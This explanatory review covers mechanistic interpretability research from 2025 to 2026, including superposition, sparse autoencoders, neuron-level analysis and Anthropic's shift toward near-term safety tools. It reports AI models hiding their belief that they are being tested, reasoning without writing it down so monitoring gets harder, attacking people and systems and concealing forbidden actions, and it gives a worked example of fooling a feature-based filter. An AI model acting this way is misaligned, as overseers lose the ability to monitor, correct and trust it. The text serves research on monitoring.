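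A variation on the two-neuron layer shows how this could work. Suppose the layer stores four properties, with the arrows (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for code, (−1, 0) for law and (0, −1) for poetry. A filter blocks any text that scores above 0.7 for law. An English legal text has the activation (−1, 0) and scores 1, so the filter blocks it. An attacker then adds a few French phrases, which add French at a strength of 0.4. The activation becomes (−0.6, 0) and the score for law falls to 0.6, so the text gets through even though its legal content is unchanged. If French and law each had their own neuron, the score would have stayed at 1.

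Adding code at the same strength gives (−1, 0.4), which still scores 1 for law. Legal texts in this layer are therefore vulnerable to French but not to code, purely because of where the arrows point. A second network with all four arrows rotated by a quarter turn would have quite different neuron values, but the angles between the arrows would be the same, so the same French phrases would fool it too.

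Real networks have far more features and arrange them less neatly, and interference may not be the only cause of successful attacks. But if interference is a major cause, a researcher who knew how a network arranges its features could predict some of its weaknesses before an attacker found them. That would be a practical use for the kind of basic science that the pragmatic side wanted researchers to justify more carefully.

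Another of Stevinson's papers found that correlations in the training data shape how the directions that represent features are arranged. Features that share a layer can end up in ordered circles or in clusters of related meaning, and researchers have observed both in language models.

For example, arrows for the twelve months fit around a circle at intervals of 30 degrees, with January next to February and opposite July. A text about January then scores 1 for January, 0.87 for February and −1 for July. So much overlap between neighbours can help if texts that mention January often mention February as well, even though it should be a serious problem by the reasoning in the first section. A text about both months scores about 1.87 for each, whereas French and law, which are 120 degrees apart, reduced each other's scores to 0.5. However, a text about January alone also gets a high score for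 February.

Interference is therefore not always an error for the network to minimise, and the claim that superposition works only when features seldom occur together needs qualifying. An SAE might correctly find twelve features for the twelve months, but a researcher reading their descriptions one by one would still miss the circle they form unless they also compared the features' directions.

### Testing and repairing the tools

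Stevinson's remaining paper introduced ContextBench, a benchmark that tests how well methods can generate fluent text that activates a particular feature inside a model or makes the model behave in a particular way.

Such methods would help researchers check their descriptions of SAE features. For example, writing many new texts to activate the living-room feature from the previous section might have shown sooner that it depended on an English phrase. Researchers could also use these methods to search for ordinary-looking prompts that make a chatbot misbehave, which is closer to the applied work Google DeepMind was asking for.

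The benchmark requires fluency because a program that can choose any string of characters may find gibberish that activates a feature very strongly. Researchers would learn little from such text about what the feature does in normal use. Strength and fluency can conflict, so a benchmark that scored only one would reward the wrong methods.

Other researchers were trying to repair SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites a San Diego workshop paper by Brzozowski, "Bimodality of Sparse Autoencoder Features is Still There and Can Be Fixed". Bimodality means that measurements cluster around two separate values, which is often a sign that two different kinds of thing have been mixed together. These four papers are too few to show how common each kind of work was, but they do show that the organisers still accepted research on improving SAEs nine months after Google DeepMind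 had made it a lower priority.

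## Pragmatic and ambitious research in the year after the workshop

Four months after San Diego, ICML (2026) included mechanistic interpretability in its list of workshops for that summer's conference in Seoul. Two days later, on 8 April, the organisers published their call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026). They did not yet know whether the workshop would be held on 10 or 11 July. Submissions were due by 8 May, and the organisers promised decisions by 12 June. They welcomed work on "all aspects of mechanistic interpretability", from new tools to theory.

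ICML credits the proposal to Andrew Lee and Ivan Arcuschin Moreno. Only Lee had helped organise the San Diego workshop. They wrote that they had designed the programme to "foster debate" between pragmatic and ambitious approaches and to present new methods. In Vienna the organisers had worried about a division between industry and academia, but two years later the field was divided over what it should aim for. Much of the new evidence on that question came out only after July.

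### Six orientations instead of two

A long survey from November 2026 divides the field more finely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe six research orientations:

- pragmatic interpretability, which aims at safety interventions and uses proxy tasks;
- ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of mechanisms;
- developmental interpretability, which describes how models learn;
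- interpretability across time, which looks for the causes of a model's behaviours;
- introspective interpretability, in which models interpret themselves;
- automated interpretability, which uses automation to make discoveries on a larger scale.

These categories overlap quite a lot. "Pragmatic" and "ambitious" describe how much understanding a researcher considers enough, while "automated" describes who does the work, so an automated method could serve either goal. Schwettmann's AI assistant, for instance, is automated but close to the pragmatic side. Speakers in San Diego had cited singular learning theory as an example of ambitious work, but as a theory of how training shapes a model, it would also fit under developmental interpretability.

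Barez had helped to organise both earlier workshops, and Mor Geva, a senior adviser on the survey, had helped to organise the one in Vienna, so this is a fairly cautious assessment from inside the field. Barez and colleagues credit SAEs with making it possible, by mid-2024, to extract features from models with billions of parameters, but they list several ways SAEs fail. Some features never activate, and some duplicate each other. Training the same SAE again from a different random start can also produce different features, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find a single definitive list of a model's concepts.

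The sparsity penalty also causes another failure, called absorption. Suppose the SAE for the two-neuron layer gains a fourth feature for legal French, with the direction (0.5, −0.87). It can now copy a French legal text perfectly either with the French and law features at strength 1 each or with the new feature alone at strength 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the pair and 0.1 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The French feature then does not activate on French legal texts, and a researcher who uses it to count French texts will miss them. A larger SAE can therefore add a missing concept, such as legal French, but make an existing feature less reliable.

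Barez and colleagues organise the survey around whether understanding models makes them safer. They argue for looking inside models because behavioural tests may miss a model that behaves well only while people are watching. But they think it "not clear" that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for catching such a model. The risks they list for the research include false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation, misuse of the methods by attackers, and taking effort away from other work. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one approach among many, to use together with behavioural tests.

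### Reading neurons directly

Researchers had turned to SAEs because they thought neurons were the wrong parts to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata presents the essay as a "working hypothesis".

Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network that early researchers in the field studied closely. They found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

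Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks used superposition to save space, the smaller ones should have combined more unrelated things in single neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence against superposition as the main explanation in this family of image networks. Language models handle far more concepts, so they need to be tested separately.

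For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

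The new figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* but also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards such cases as one job expanding to related things, but a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata does not put much weight on the exact number, but says early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one.

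Counting by poles also allows a mild kind of superposition. For example, the layer from the previous section has arrows for French (1, 0), code (0, 1), law (−1, 0) and poetry (0, −1). The first neuron's positive pole means French and its negative pole means law, while the second neuron's poles mean code and poetry. Each pole has exactly one meaning, so the layer would get a perfect score. Yet it stores four features in two neurons, and an attacker can still add French phrases to hide a legal text from the filter.

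If each pole of a neuron represents only one feature, though, a layer with 10,000 neurons can represent at most 20,000 features, unless some features exist only as combinations of neurons. The largest SAEs in the 2025 tests had about a million features.

### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, measuring what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it activate. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, responds both to a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although it looks as if it has two unrelated jobs when judged only by its inputs.

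In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread across more neurons. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented related concepts.

This does not confirm Cammarata's 90 percent, because a neuron can respond to a mixture of inputs and still write only one thing. The result also depends on how well researchers can read a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which estimates which words a direction inside the model will make more likely. It averages, over many positions in a text, how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had reported in October that some positions add a lot of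 noise to this average, and they offered an improved version. Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap tested their ideas by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

If these findings hold up, researchers have less reason to start by training an SAE. Neurons need no extra training, and because they are part of the network itself, reading them avoids the copying error that hurt the SAE in Google DeepMind's test.

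However, neurons did not solve the practical problem that had counted against SAEs in 2025. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, which is closer to the kind of exploration that Peng and colleagues had recommended for SAEs.

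### How many neurons a person would have to read

Gleave had said in San Diego that large models probably have no explanation simple enough for people to follow. Readable neurons are some evidence against this, but an explanation also has to cover how the neurons work together.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning only a few matter at a time. They tested this on a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent.

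A little-known group, inneratom-ai (2026), then extended the test to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It allowed the same 2.9 percent increase and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

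The post's title is overstated. Even if a model needs 286,000 neurons for a token, each could have a single clear meaning, and inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of the 90 percent figure. The neuron count is more relevant to the ambitious goal. Gao and colleagues took about a day to work out a circuit with a handful of neurons, so to understand hundreds of thousands, people would need either a way to group them or AI to do most of the analysis.

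### Translating activations into text

By then, Anthropic already had a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of breaking it into a list of parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate recovery.

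The principle is the same as in an SAE, with a text in place of the list of feature strengths. The text can describe a French contract as "a legal document in French" without a separate feature for that combination. But recovering the activation accurately does not guarantee that the description is true. If the first copy always wrote "a Belgian court ruling" for French legal texts, the second could learn which activation that phrase stood for. The pair would score well, but the description would mislead a reader about what the activation represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, though they found that the explanations became more informative during training.

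Researchers used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods. To make the steering vector for test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers had to know what they were looking for, whereas the tool's written descriptions can reveal such a belief without anyone naming it first. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool also did better than those using the baseline methods. These results are stronger evidence for the practical value of unsupervised tools than existed for SAEs in December 2025.

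### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, a year and two days after Google DeepMind published its pragmatic programme, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now gives more attention to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

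Lindsey's reasons come from how recent models behave. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, but models are getting better at thinking without writing anything down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other systems have also attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why a model did something like this, investigators often need to know what it was "thinking" at the time.

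This makes part of the pragmatic advice from 2025 look dated. Google DeepMind had recommended simple methods such as reading a model's reasoning, which had helped to explain the Gemini shutdown case. That method would be much less useful if a model worked out the same plan without writing it down. Pragmatic researchers therefore have a stronger reason to study activations than a year earlier, although they still don't need a complete account of the network to do so.

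They also have no dependable substitute for written reasoning yet. Lindsey considers tools that translate activations into text too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. These tools can still catch some problems that other monitoring would miss.

Gao argued in 2025 that it is hard to know when a safety method will fail without knowing why it works, and that argument applies to this programme too. The objection is somewhat weaker because, with a horizon of 6 to 18 months, Anthropic could retrain its monitors for each new model. But Anthropic would still have to notice when a monitor's descriptions had become wrong, and a description can be wrong even when the activation recovered from it is nearly perfect.
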